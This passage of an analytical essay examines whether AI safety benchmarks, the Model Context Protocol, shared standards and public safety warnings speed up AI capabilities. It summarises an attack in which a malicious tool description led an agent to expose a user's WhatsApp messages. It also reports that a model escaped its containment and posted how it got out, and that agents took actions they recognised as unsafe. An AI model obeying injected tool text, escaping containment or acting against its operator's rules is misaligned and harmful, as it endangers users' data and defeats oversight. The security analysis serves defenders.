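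Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a strong trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The 2024 study had more models, but too few to make its borderline results firm. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.4 across 26 models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. For chat models on BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation is 0.29 in the conference version of the paper and −0.37 in the version used for the table above. The very high and very low correlations are much more reliable than those in between.

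Results from newer models also support the distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and reports that in several, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, compares 15 recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of the 15 but barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, whose capability score was more than a point lower.

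### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A safety benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still be a bad test of safety. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

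Most of these benchmarks were not about safety, so the criticism applies to capability scores too. Ren and colleagues' 12 tests included GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid, but think that models have probably scored higher over time because they saw its questions in training. Combining 12 tests reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them, but not of a flaw they share.

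The Oxford-led review recommends that a benchmark measure only what it is meant to measure. If a safety test requires general knowledge, for example, its designers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the safety scores to account for it. This addresses the cause of some high correlations with general capability, whereas calculating the correlation only shows that there may be a problem.

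Safety benchmarks also have other weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent tested only for risks that were already well understood. In 79 percent, the main result was a pass rate, which gives a rude answer the same weight as a usable weapon design.

### How a consortium should choose a shared benchmark

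Labs that want to adopt a safety benchmark together should first decide whether to use it as a warning or as a target to improve on. adamk and colleagues limit their criticism to benchmarks used as targets. METR's time horizon is meant to track capability, so it can serve as a warning even if it correlates highly with general capability. But that correlation would be a serious reason not to give labs credit for safety when they lengthen the horizon.

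Before adopting a benchmark as a target, the consortium should test it on several dozen models from many developers and publish the correlation between safety scores and general capability, along with its margin of error and the slope. It should analyse base models and safety-trained models separately. Its members can also run the benchmark on the same model before and after safety training, which outsiders usually can't do. If the safety score rises and general capability hardly changes, the benchmark can detect safety work that doesn't add to capabilities.

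When a score rises steeply with capability, labs can still use it as a minimum standard, but a ranking by raw score would mostly reward the most capable model. A fairer ranking would compare each model with others of similar capability. If models at a certain level average 70 and one scores 78, its developer should get credit for the 8 points. The consortium would have to write this adjustment into the official score. Ren and colleagues describe how early research on robustness to corrupted images controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that didn't.

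A low correlation with general capability isn't enough to approve a benchmark, because a test that produced random numbers would have one too. The consortium should also check that a method known to improve safety raises the score, and that a trivial strategy doesn't score well. Wang and colleagues tried a trivial strategy on R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether they were unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.69, which beat five of the 21 real models.

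Benchmarks with a strong negative correlation with general capability often measure the problems that most need joint work, since general progress is making them worse. But a lab can improve some of these scores by making its model less useful. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A consortium should therefore pair a test of refusal with a test of excessive refusal, and require good results on both.

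The consortium would have to repeat all this with each generation of models, because new training methods can change the correlations. If scores on a benchmark start to rise with capability because an effective safety method has become standard, the labs can stop competing on that benchmark and work on something else.

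## Common standards for AI agents

AI companies can also agree on how their models connect to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for messages between AI applications and the tools and data they use, such as calendars, company databases and collections of code. Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on it in the summer of 2024, and the company released it for anyone to use on 25 November that year.

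MCP began as product work, unlike RLHF, which began as safety work and turned out to improve products. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says the protocol aims to help frontier models produce better responses, since even the best were "constrained by their isolation from data". MCP's developers added a standard way to control access only in March 2025. It is still a good test of whether common rules speed up AI, because competitors now run it together and it removed an obstacle that all of them faced.

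OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google said within weeks that it would too. On 9 December Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely shared software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. Labs have good reason to avoid building products around a format that a rival controls, so the transfer probably made other labs more willing to depend on MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in early 2026.

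### What passes between a model and a tool

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, uses the example of a weather service. When a user asks about the weather in New York, this happens:

1. The AI application asks a *server*, a program that offers tools, which tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs. One tool, called get_weather, needs a city name or zip code.
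2. The application shows the model this list along with the user's question. The model chooses get_weather and fills in "New York".
3. The application sends the tool's name and the input to the server.
4. The server returns a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and the model uses it to write an answer.

If a call fails, the server can return the reason. For example, a model that tries to book a flight for a past date gets a message that the date must be in the future, and can retry with a corrected date.

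The model only writes a request. The application contacts the weather service, so it can check the request or ask the user first. But the model reads the tool's description and reply as text, and models can't reliably tell information from instructions hidden in that text. Most of the attacks described below exploit this weakness.

### Why a shared interface spreads

Without a common protocol, each model needs a separate connector for each tool, so ten models and 200 tools need 10 × 200 = 2,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each model and each tool needs one adapter, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210 adapters. Adding an eleventh model would then take one new adapter instead of 200 new connectors.

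A lab gains nothing from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) if no other lab uses it. Connecting one model to 200 tools takes 200 connectors without the protocol and 201 with it, one for each tool and one for the model. The saving comes entirely from rivals using the same format, so coordination clearly makes AI cheaper to deploy in this case. Without a shared format, a popular lab can persuade software companies to write connectors for its model, while a small lab would have to write most of them itself. Like public benchmarks, MCP may therefore help smaller labs more than it helps the leader.

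The figure of 2,000 overstates the saving, because nobody would have built all those connectors. If 20 tools accounted for most of the work, ten labs could have covered them with 200 connectors, which large companies can easily build. The protocol mainly added access to the many less popular tools that no lab would have bothered to connect.

### How much people use it

Developers who build with MCP usually download a ready-made software library. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Over 4.5 billion of the 5 billion downloads since the launch came in the past year.

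Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems often download the same library every time they rebuild a program. Counts of tool calls are better. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level. It doesn't give the January number, which may have been small. There are also signs of serious use inside companies. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, agents now make nearly 20 percent of monthly interactive queries.

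These figures don't measure how much of the growth MCP caused. Models became much better at using tools over the same two years, so people would have wanted to connect them anyway. OpenAI tried its own format, ChatGPT plugins, in 2023 and dropped it about a year later. That suggests a shared format was worth something, but also that people had little reason to use one while models were weaker. If Anthropic hadn't released MCP, another standard would probably have appeared within a year or so, since every large lab was building agents by 2025.

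### One place to fix flaws, and one interface to attack

A common protocol can make agents easier to control. A company can check every agent's identity in the same way, limit what each one may read or change, and record all their actions in one format. A common protocol also lets its maintainers fix some flaws centrally. If 2,000 separate connectors handled logins badly, many teams would have to find and fix the problem. With MCP, the maintainers can correct the specification and shared libraries, and the owners of the 210 adapters then install the update.

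MCP makes these things possible, but many of its users have not done them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the protocol's security in May 2026. Its report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, concludes that the protocol spread faster than its security developed. Logins were optional, and many developers left them out. Those who included them often gave every user the same permissions, without distinguishing between reading a file and deleting it. Many systems kept few logs or none. After a user had approved a server, the server's owner could often change what it did without asking for approval again.

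The specification says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must", so an application that runs every call without asking still complies. The protocol's documentation, which the NSA quotes, says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

Three of the NSA's examples show what can go wrong:

- The MCP server for GitHub received blanket access to a user's code. A malicious tool could read private projects and publish their contents in public ones.
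- Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions that led the agent to expose the user's messages. The description was harmless at installation and changed after the second use.
- MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, accepted unverified messages, so an attacker could use it to run code on a developer's computer.

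The WhatsApp attack needed two servers, and neither alone would have exposed the messages. An agent with *n* servers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for 10 servers and 190 for 20, so doubling the number of servers roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. Most pairs are harmless, but few users will check even 45.

Some of these weaknesses now have fixes. The maintainers released a major new version of the protocol in July 2026, and its release notes list several security changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

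| Weakness | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector let attackers run code | Version 0.14.1 closed the hole | Developers must install it |
| An application could confuse one login service with another | Applications must check which service issued a login code | Servers can still run without a login |
| Attackers could take over a session, an ongoing connection between application and server | The July version removed sessions from the protocol | An attacker may still be able to use a stolen login token |
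| Company gateways had to open each message to see which tool an agent wanted | The tool's name now appears on the outside of the message, so a gateway can block it directly | Companies must set the rules |
| Many servers couldn't easily stop to ask the user for confirmation | A server can return a question and wait for the application to try again with the answer | Servers don't have to ask |

Maintainers had been working on some of the login problems since at least the previous autumn, so the NSA's review can't fully explain the improvements. The WhatsApp attack is harder to prevent, because an agent has to read a tool's description to use the tool. The July release notes don't mention a requirement to ask users again when an approved description changes. The release also begins phasing out the protocol's own logging feature, so companies will have to keep records by other means.

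Most of this evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, and it shows little about how much harm attackers have done. Separate connectors would also have had flaws, and an agent that reads strangers' text and has access to private data is vulnerable however its tools connect. MCP probably made this worse mainly by making it easy to connect more tools, and making each connection safer doesn't fully offset that.

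### What the American standards agency wants

On 17 February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agents. The Center, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the programme will ensure that agents are widely adopted with confidence, act securely for their users and work well with other systems. NIST also hopes to secure American dominance in the technology. It thinks agents are limited by their ability to interact with outside systems and internal data. Anthropic wrote almost exactly the same thing about models in 2024.

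According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will write voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, reduce barriers to shared protocols, and research agents' security and identity. It also planned meetings, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. Faster adoption is one of the programme's main goals, and security is partly a means to it. Anyone judging the programme should therefore treat the extra adoption as intended, rather than as a side effect (a capability externality), and ask how much safety comes with it.

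The work on identity could have a considerable effect. If an employee's agent logs in to a bank with the employee's password, the bank can't tell from its records whether the person or the agent moved the money, and it can't shut out the agent without shutting out the employee too. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about agents' identity and permissions. Fisher (2026) then argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. A good solution would make agents easier to hold to account and remove one of a bank's best reasons for not using them.

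NIST's guidance on incidents does much less to increase adoption. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers incidents in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors are secure, shutting the agent down, strengthening its containment before it resumes work, and notifying the government. Following them brings a lab few new customers, so they speed up capabilities only slightly. But this also gives labs less reason to comply unless somebody checks, as auditors do under the White House Accord of September 2026.

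The document defines an agent in the ordinary way, as a generative model with software that gives it tools, so "super intelligence" in the title doesn't refer to a new kind of system. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that an executive order in September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The order is probably also why NIST's centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

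### Standards that impose duties

The European Union's AI Act relies on a different kind of standard, called *harmonised standards*. The Act requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to manage the system's risks, make sure it keeps logs, allow for human oversight and protect it against attack. The law describes these duties in general terms, and the standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the duties it covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it meets those duties.

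The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Companies faced duties without the standards meant to explain them, and the EU postponed the duties. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, a delay of a year.

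MCP went from release to joint ownership by competitors in about a year. The first of the European duties will take effect more than four years after the Commission asked for the standards. The comparison is a little unfair because the EU's standards cover far more and many more people have to agree on them, but the incentives also differ. Each company that adopts MCP gains access to everyone else's tools and makes the protocol more valuable to the rest. Logs and human oversight, like other safety work, mostly benefit people other than those who fund them. Without a legal duty or pressure from customers, companies will probably agree on how to connect agents to tools well before they agree on safeguards.

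One remedy is to require safeguards for connecting. The Agentic AI Foundation could turn some of the specification's recommendations into requirements, and refuse to list servers that handle private data without a login. Developers could ignore the requirements or use an older version of the specification, and a weather server shouldn't need the same protection as a bank's. Still, companies want access to the shared tools, which gives the foundation some influence that a separate safety standard would lack.

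Standards that impose duties can also speed up adoption by reassuring buyers. The postponement therefore saves sellers money and lets them launch sooner, but it also makes cautious buyers wait longer. Its effect on the frontier is probably small, because these duties apply to particular uses of AI and not to the training of the most capable models.

### Does wider use count as capability growth?

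The argument against counting this as a capability gain is that the model stays the same. Connecting a model to 200 tools doesn't change its parameters or its score on a mathematics test taken without them. It also doesn't gain a new ability when a million more people use it to check their calendars. If every increase in use counted, lower prices and faster internet connections would be capability gains too.

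The counterargument is that people use and misuse whole systems, including their tools. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps and leaves the user to open the calendar, find the document and send the email, while an agent with tools does all this itself. GPT-4's tenfold gain on SWE-bench from better scaffolding shows how much the software around a model can matter. Tools also matter for safety, since an agent that can transfer money is more dangerous than a model that can only describe how to do it.

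These effects are best counted separately. If a connection lets an agent do a task it couldn't do before, the system has become more capable. If more people use the agent for the same tasks, its capabilities haven't changed, but more people are exposed to its mistakes and its developer earns more. The developer may later spend that money on better models, though, as with METR's chart, the extra spending would have to be large to make much difference.

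MCP has also contributed more directly to training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub, created over 20,000 artificial ones, and used both to generate training examples for its Kimi K2 model. The common format made the real tools easy to collect and use. The shared standard improved capabilities, though probably only modestly, since Moonshot created most of the tools itself and could have found others in ordinary software documentation.

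In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets servers using the protocol supply "skills", or written guidance on how to do a particular job, as well as data. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) says skills help the model with "longer, multi-step work", such as designing an online shop from start to finish. If skills work, agents should be able to complete longer tasks without any change to the model.

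Researchers could measure how much of this gain comes from the shared standard by giving one model the same set of long tasks under three conditions: without tools, with tools its developer had connected separately, and with the full range of tools available through MCP. The difference between the first two would show the value of tools in general, which labs would have pursued anyway. Only the difference between the second and third would come from the shared standard, and it may be quite small for everyday office work.

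## Safety warnings that tell rivals how far a lab has got

A lab can speed up its rivals by telling the public that its new model is dangerous, even if it shares no technique, test or format with them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected technology and security companies access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

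The same announcement told every other lab that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one.

### What defenders gained

In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

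Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
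| Maintainers fixed it, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. More than 3,000 of the reports went out without an outside check, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. It also found that attackers had exploited just 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But maintainers may have fixed the flaws in time, and the count leaves out flaws that are still secret. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't count what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes may well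 be the project's largest benefit.

The defenders' head start is also shrinking. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In November it announced that it would cut the time it keeps a serious flaw private from 90 days to 30 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic is making the change, which applies from 2027, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw (Zorz, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026).

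### What rivals did next

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme loosens restrictions on security work for people who prove their identity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with extra training for security work. It refuses fewer requests and can look for flaws in a compiled program without the source code. On 7 May, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). By then GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities and Chinese labs were racing to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

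The public record does not show that Anthropic's warning caused any of these moves, although the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI had started its programme in February, and in its April announcement it described the expansion as preparation for its own coming models and did not mention Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, those reports were wrong, because no lab can build a frontier model from scratch in two or three weeks. The warning could at most have changed when OpenAI released a nearly finished model, or how many people could use it.

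The date of the warning is also uncertain. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft blog post describing the model and its risks leaked before the announcement. A rival that reacted to the leak would have started before 7 April, so comparing its behaviour before and after that date would understate the effect.

The Chinese company Z.ai is a clearer example of a rival working on the capability itself. In August it introduced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws, using practice in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, a Mythos-class model released in June. Z.ai also reported a score on ExploitBench, a test of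 building working attacks. Anthropic had supported the development of ExploitBench to help researchers track this danger, and within months a competitor was using it to show how good its model was, much as labs had done with SWE-bench Verified. But Z.ai had commercial reasons to build and promote such a model even without a warning from Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's caution spread as well. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and Baptista and Chen noticed that its announcement echoed the language of Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's *weights*, the files needed to run it. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

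### A rumour that moved a lab within a day

Mathematics provides better evidence that labs respond to news of progress. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One is whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems, and it started work on all the open ones, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). When its system solved a related problem, the company moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the first agents started, roughly 10,000 of them working together had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

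The rumour exaggerated work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes itself. A lab can therefore speed up in response to progress that its rival hasn't made.

OpenAI also credits a jump in the performance of a model it was training, which would have been a good reason to try hard problems even without the rumour. In Scientific American, Buckmaster said instead that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing of his work. On either account, the news quickly changed what OpenAI did. But the company only had to redirect an existing model for less than a week, and nothing in the rumour suggested that the work was dangerous. A lab that responds to a safety warning may have to bring forward an expensive training run, and the warning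 will have told it that the result could do harm.

### Ding's model of a warning

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) asks when knowing about a danger would be enough to hold a rival back. In Ding's model, one lab tests its AI and learns three things privately: whether it has hard evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to document and report the danger. Its rival sees only whether the lab issues a warning. A warning proves that the danger is real. It also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lab's research is advanced, because advanced projects find evidence of danger more often.

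The rival now has a reason to slow down, because the danger makes rushing riskier, and a reason to speed up, because an early investment is worth more if the other lab is ahead but still within reach. It speeds up only if it puts the chance that the other lab is advanced at or above a break-even value, *u*. Ding calls this pursuit. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival instead.

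The lab gets a reward *b* for warning, which includes its own protection from an accident and any outside benefit, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Against this it must set the cost of reporting and the loss it suffers if the rival pursues. If reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and *C*, the share of dangerous findings that labs report is:

share reported = (b − K × x) / C

Here *x* is the chance that a warning leads to pursuit, and *K* is how much the lab loses if it does. An advanced lab has a valuable lead, so its loss, *K_H*, is larger than a less advanced lab's loss, *K_L*. Advanced labs therefore stay silent more often, even with the same evidence of danger.

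Suppose advanced labs make 60 percent of dangerous findings (*q* = 0.6), the rival breaks even on pursuit when 50 percent of warnings come from advanced labs (*u* = 0.5), K_H is 2, K_L is 1, C is 6 and the reward is 1.5. If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of lab would report 25 percent of their findings. Advanced labs would then issue 60 percent of warnings, which would make pursuit worthwhile. But if the rival pursued every warning, advanced labs would lose 2 to gain 1.5, so they would never warn. Only less advanced labs would still issue warnings, and pursuit wouldn't be worthwhile.

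The model settles between these extremes, where exactly half of the warnings come from advanced labs and the rival is indifferent. The chance of pursuit is then *b* divided by a threshold:

threshold = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 4

With a reward of 1.5, the chance is 1.5/4, or 37.5 percent. Out of 100 dangerous findings, advanced labs make 60 and report 12.5 percent of them, or 7.5 warnings. Less advanced labs make 40 and report 18.75 percent, which is also 7.5 warnings. Overall, labs report 15 percent of dangerous findings.

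Now suppose a government doubles the reward to 3 because it wants more warnings. Labs then report 30 percent of their dangerous findings, twice as many as before. But the chance that a warning leads to pursuit also doubles, to 75 percent, so pursuit quadruples from about 5.6 cases per 100 dangerous findings to 22.5.

An auditor checking the warnings would find nothing wrong, because all of them would be accurate and half would still come from advanced labs. The damage would appear only in how rivals responded. If fewer than half of the dangerous findings came from advanced labs, a warning would never prompt pursuit.

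It seems odd for a rival to respond at random, but Ding also analyses a case where rivals have different costs, and some speed up while others don't. In that case, a higher reward still increases both warnings and pursuit, but the share of warnings from advanced labs also rises slightly.

The Mythos announcement doesn't fit the model exactly. Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning, so rivals could see much of its progress directly. Ding leaves such results out of the model to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone.

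### When warnings still lower risk

Ding also proves that if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both it and its rival, voluntary warnings make that accident less likely than it would be if labs couldn't warn anyone. This holds even though some warnings prompt pursuit. The lab has to pay for the report and faces any pursuit that follows, so it will warn only if the protection outweighs the added danger.

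Outside rewards remove this guarantee. In Ding's own numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders take precautions, but pursuit raises it by 4. The table applies these figures to the example above, assuming the lab would lose 25 units in an accident. The 3 points of protection are therefore worth 0.75 units to the lab.

| Reward for warning | Findings reported | Chance of pursuit | Change in accident risk per warning | Average change per dangerous finding |
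|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 7.5% | 19% | −2.25 points | −0.17 points |
| 1.5 | 15% | 37.5% | −1.5 points | −0.23 points |
| 3 | 30% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

A small subsidy helps here because the lab warns too rarely, ignoring the harm an accident would do to others. A subsidy of 1.5 reduces risk the most. At 3, the extra pursuit cancels the benefit, and above 3, warnings make an accident more likely.

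We shouldn't apply the guarantee to Mythos Preview. Sam Altman described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing", and if there is any truth in that, the company had an outside reward. Anthropic may have warned mainly to protect people, but a public warning about a powerful model also advertises the model. A company may also care more about harm to its own customers than about harm that a hurried rival does to everyone else. The warning may still have lowered risk, but we can't infer that from Anthropic's willingness to issue it.

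The guarantee also covers only one accident. If pursuit brings all later models forward by a month, safety researchers have one month less to work on every other danger too, and Ding's calculation doesn't include that loss.

### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

Older models of AI races start from what the competitors know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

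In a simple version of the model, two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI is safe. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

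If both capabilities are public, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, for example, the other team could win by choosing a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30 percent chance of a safe victory to losing. The leader has to go down to 0.2 to rule this out. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

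More information makes disaster more likely on average, but not in every race. If a team knows it leads by 0.6, it can keep a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. News about a rival is therefore dangerous mainly when it reveals a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) also finds that the effect of information on danger depends on the kind of race.

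These models treat what each competitor can see as fixed, whereas Ding's lab chooses whether to reveal anything. The danger from a warning like Anthropic's therefore depends partly on how close rivals believe they are. If they believed the reports of a six-month gap, they had good reason to think they could catch up.

### What a lab can leave out

A lab can reduce this danger by being careful about what it publishes. Three years before Mythos, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed several ways in which testing for dangerous capabilities could spread them:

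- *Results* can show that a new kind of attack is possible and so attract investment in it. The researchers repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built.
- *Test questions* can serve as training data for a model with the same dangerous skill.
- *Elicitation techniques*, the methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities, also help people who want to misuse a similar model.
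- *Trained models* are dangerous in themselves if researchers have deliberately made them good at causing harm.

The researchers also worried that a developer might rush a release after learning about a competitor's product, or sacrifice safety after learning that it was behind. Testing can also do harm directly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Mythos Preview escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it, connected to the internet and posted details of how it got out.

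Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other promptly about serious alignment problems, usually with only a general description of how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would report only that its model had passed a threshold. Developers could set the thresholds high so that these reports revealed little, and would hold back further details until release.

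Anthropic told its rivals much more than this by publishing benchmark results before general release. It had a reasonable excuse, since software companies might not have rearranged their work for a bare statement that a model had passed a threshold. But it could have shown those companies the evidence privately. It did keep the details of unfixed flaws secret. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. Labs could use the same method for dangerous test results, by publishing the hash before release and the result afterwards.

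### Confidential channels

Ding's model suggests that a private way to report dangers would help a great deal. In the example with a reward of 3, warnings did no good on balance. Suppose labs could instead report confidentially, through a channel that reaches fewer defenders and so lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. A lab that used it would lose 0.25 of its reward but avoid pursuit.

Advanced labs lose the most from pursuit, so some of them switch to the confidential channel. The chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from 75 percent to 12.5 percent, the level at which an advanced lab's expected loss from a public warning (2 × 0.125 = 0.25) equals its loss from reporting privately. If pursuit were any more likely, every advanced lab would report privately, and the rival would have no reason to pursue labs that issue public warnings. Labs now report 47 percent of dangerous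 findings, up from 30 percent, and the average reduction in accident risk rises from zero to about 1.1 points per dangerous finding. In Ding's own example, a similar channel makes the reduction more than six times larger.

These gains depend on rivals not learning about the confidential reports, which is hard to ensure. Project Glasswing couldn't have stayed secret from rivals even without a public announcement, because two of its launch partners, Google and Microsoft, develop competing models. Information shared among 50 organisations is also likely to leak before long.

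Warnings shared through the Frontier Model Forum can also show rivals how far a lab has got. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, about threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and about capabilities that could endanger national security or public safety.

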